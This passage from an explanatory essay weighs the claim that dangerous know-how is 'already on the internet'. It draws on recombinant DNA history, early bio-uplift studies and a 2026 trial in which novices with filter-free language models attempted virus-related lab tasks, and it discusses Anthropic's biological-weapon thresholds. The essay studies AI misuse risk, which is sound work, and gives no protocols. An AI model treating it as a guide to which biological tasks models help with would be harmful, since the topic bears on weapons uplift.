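Cohen sent the results to the director of the National Institutes of Health before publication, and opponents of the bills used them in Congress. That September, Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill, one of the strictest, citing new evidence about the risks. Congress never passed any of the bills. The experiment was one reason, and hard lobbying by scientists was another.

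Critics reasonably replied that Chang and Cohen had treated the bacteria in the laboratory so that they would take up the mouse DNA. The experiment showed that bacteria could do the joining, but not whether or how often they did it in the wild. Even if the joining does happen in nature, it might happen only once in a million years, and a laboratory that does it every week would make it far more common.

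More direct evidence about the danger came the same year from specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories was very unlikely to become one that could cause an epidemic, whatever ordinary experiments people did with it. To start an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the gut, spread from person to person and cause disease, and a few foreign genes don't give it all of these abilities. In this case the limit was acquiring those abilities rather than joining DNA, so making DNA easy to join added little risk.

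The defenders' factual claim has held up well. When biologists began to read whole genomes, they found many genes that had moved between distant species. Cultivated sweet potatoes, for example, carry genes from a soil bacterium. Nobody has traced an epidemic to an accident in half a century of recombinant DNA research.

Their argument is much weaker against deliberate misuse. Genes in nature move largely at random, and most of the results are useless to the organism, but a scientist can choose a combination for a purpose. The Soviet Union, for example, used genetic engineering in its secret biological weapons programme.

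### "It is already on the internet"

When people worry that a chatbot will help somebody make a biological weapon, the usual reply is that the information is already on the internet. Two experiments from early 2024 seemed to support this. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet and a language model and others with only the internet. Experts who rated the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI gave similar written tasks to 50 biologists and 50 students. Participants who had GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was again not statistically significant.

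These results are out of date because the models were far weaker than today's. They also cover only planning, not laboratory work, and a person who can write a sensible plan may still lack the skill to carry it out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

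The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. For the second group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI answers in search engines. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

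The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed certain success rates to decide how many participants they needed. They also cite a separate survey in which subject experts and people with good forecasting records predicted the result.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
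| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The researchers and the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were, and expected the models to more than double the success rate. People who already know how to do something often misjudge how well beginners will do, as the experiments on the curse of knowledge also found.

The difference between four successes and five is very weak evidence by itself. If two more people in the model group had finished, the comparison would have favoured the models. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

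### Signs of a modest effect

The other results mostly favour the models. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

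Hong and colleagues combined this evidence by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimate that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. So there was probably some uplift, very likely less than threefold, and possibly none.

They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims (0.005 instead of the usual 0.05), and neither result for growing cells would meet it. But by the same standard, a trial this small can't show that the models were useless.

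Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Heavy users did no better than light users at growing cells. For the most difficult task, the models often recommended the wrong materials.

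These results support the conclusion of "it is already on the internet", but they contradict its suggestion that anybody who can search the web can already do the dangerous thing. Of the 76 people who had the internet, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, 71 could not complete the three central tasks. Most of them lacked practical skill, which people learn by watching and doing, and neither the internet nor the language models of 2025 provided enough of it. More written information therefore added little, much as more false stories add little when nobody has time to read them.

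The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and the tasks were separate. It may also have understated what the models could do, since participants had only four hours of training in using them. Companies with an interest in the result partly funded the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The funders had no authority over how the researchers ran it.

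### The newer models

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do. *Principles and Guidelines* makes the general point that one trial is evidence about one combination of models, users and tasks, not about AI as a whole.

The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter safeguards without knowing whether the model needed them. The trial found a modest effect, but it couldn't rule out one nearly as large as a 2.6-fold increase, which would be worth preventing. The result therefore doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

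Anthropic has two thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for new kinds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement, but doubted that the company's tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

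These are a company's decisions about its own products, and it treats a model as having reached a threshold partly out of caution. The decisions don't show what a new trial with beginners would find, but they do mean that Anthropic no longer relies on "it is already on the internet" for known weapons. If newer models can use a camera to point out a beginner's mistakes, they might supply some of the practical skill that was missing in 2025.

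### When the objection holds

The cron-job objection can be right for two different reasons, and either is enough.

The objection holds only if the people who would do the harm can already do as much of it as they want with the old tool, and would take the trouble to use it. Political campaigns could pay a video editor, and the government behind the espionage campaign of 2025 could have hired ten hackers. The objection failed for Grok because most of the people who typed a sentence under a photograph would probably not have spent an afternoon doing the same with the old tool.

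The objection also holds when something else limits the harm and the new system leaves that limit in place. Voters' attention limited the effect of fake election images, a lack of practical skill limited the beginners in Boston, and the weakness of laboratory bacteria limited the danger of recombinant DNA. The objection fails if the system also supplies what was missing. Grok did this when it published the pictures it made, and downloadable hacking frameworks did it for criminals who could not have built their own.

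For the argument to work, the old tool also has to cause the same kind of harm as the new one. Pointing out that nature moves genes between species was a fair answer to people who feared an accident, since accidents in nature are a reasonable baseline for accidents in a laboratory. But it didn't address the fear that somebody would design a weapon.

How sure we need to be that a new tool adds little risk depends on the damage it could do. If it made spam 1.4 times as common, people would delete a few more messages. If a biological attack that could kill a million people had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, making it 1.4 times as likely would add 400 expected deaths a year. "It adds very little" can therefore be good enough for spam but not for a biological attack.

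Finally, the comparison has to be recent. Building the framework was a bottleneck for hackers in 2025, but that bottleneck had mostly disappeared a year later.
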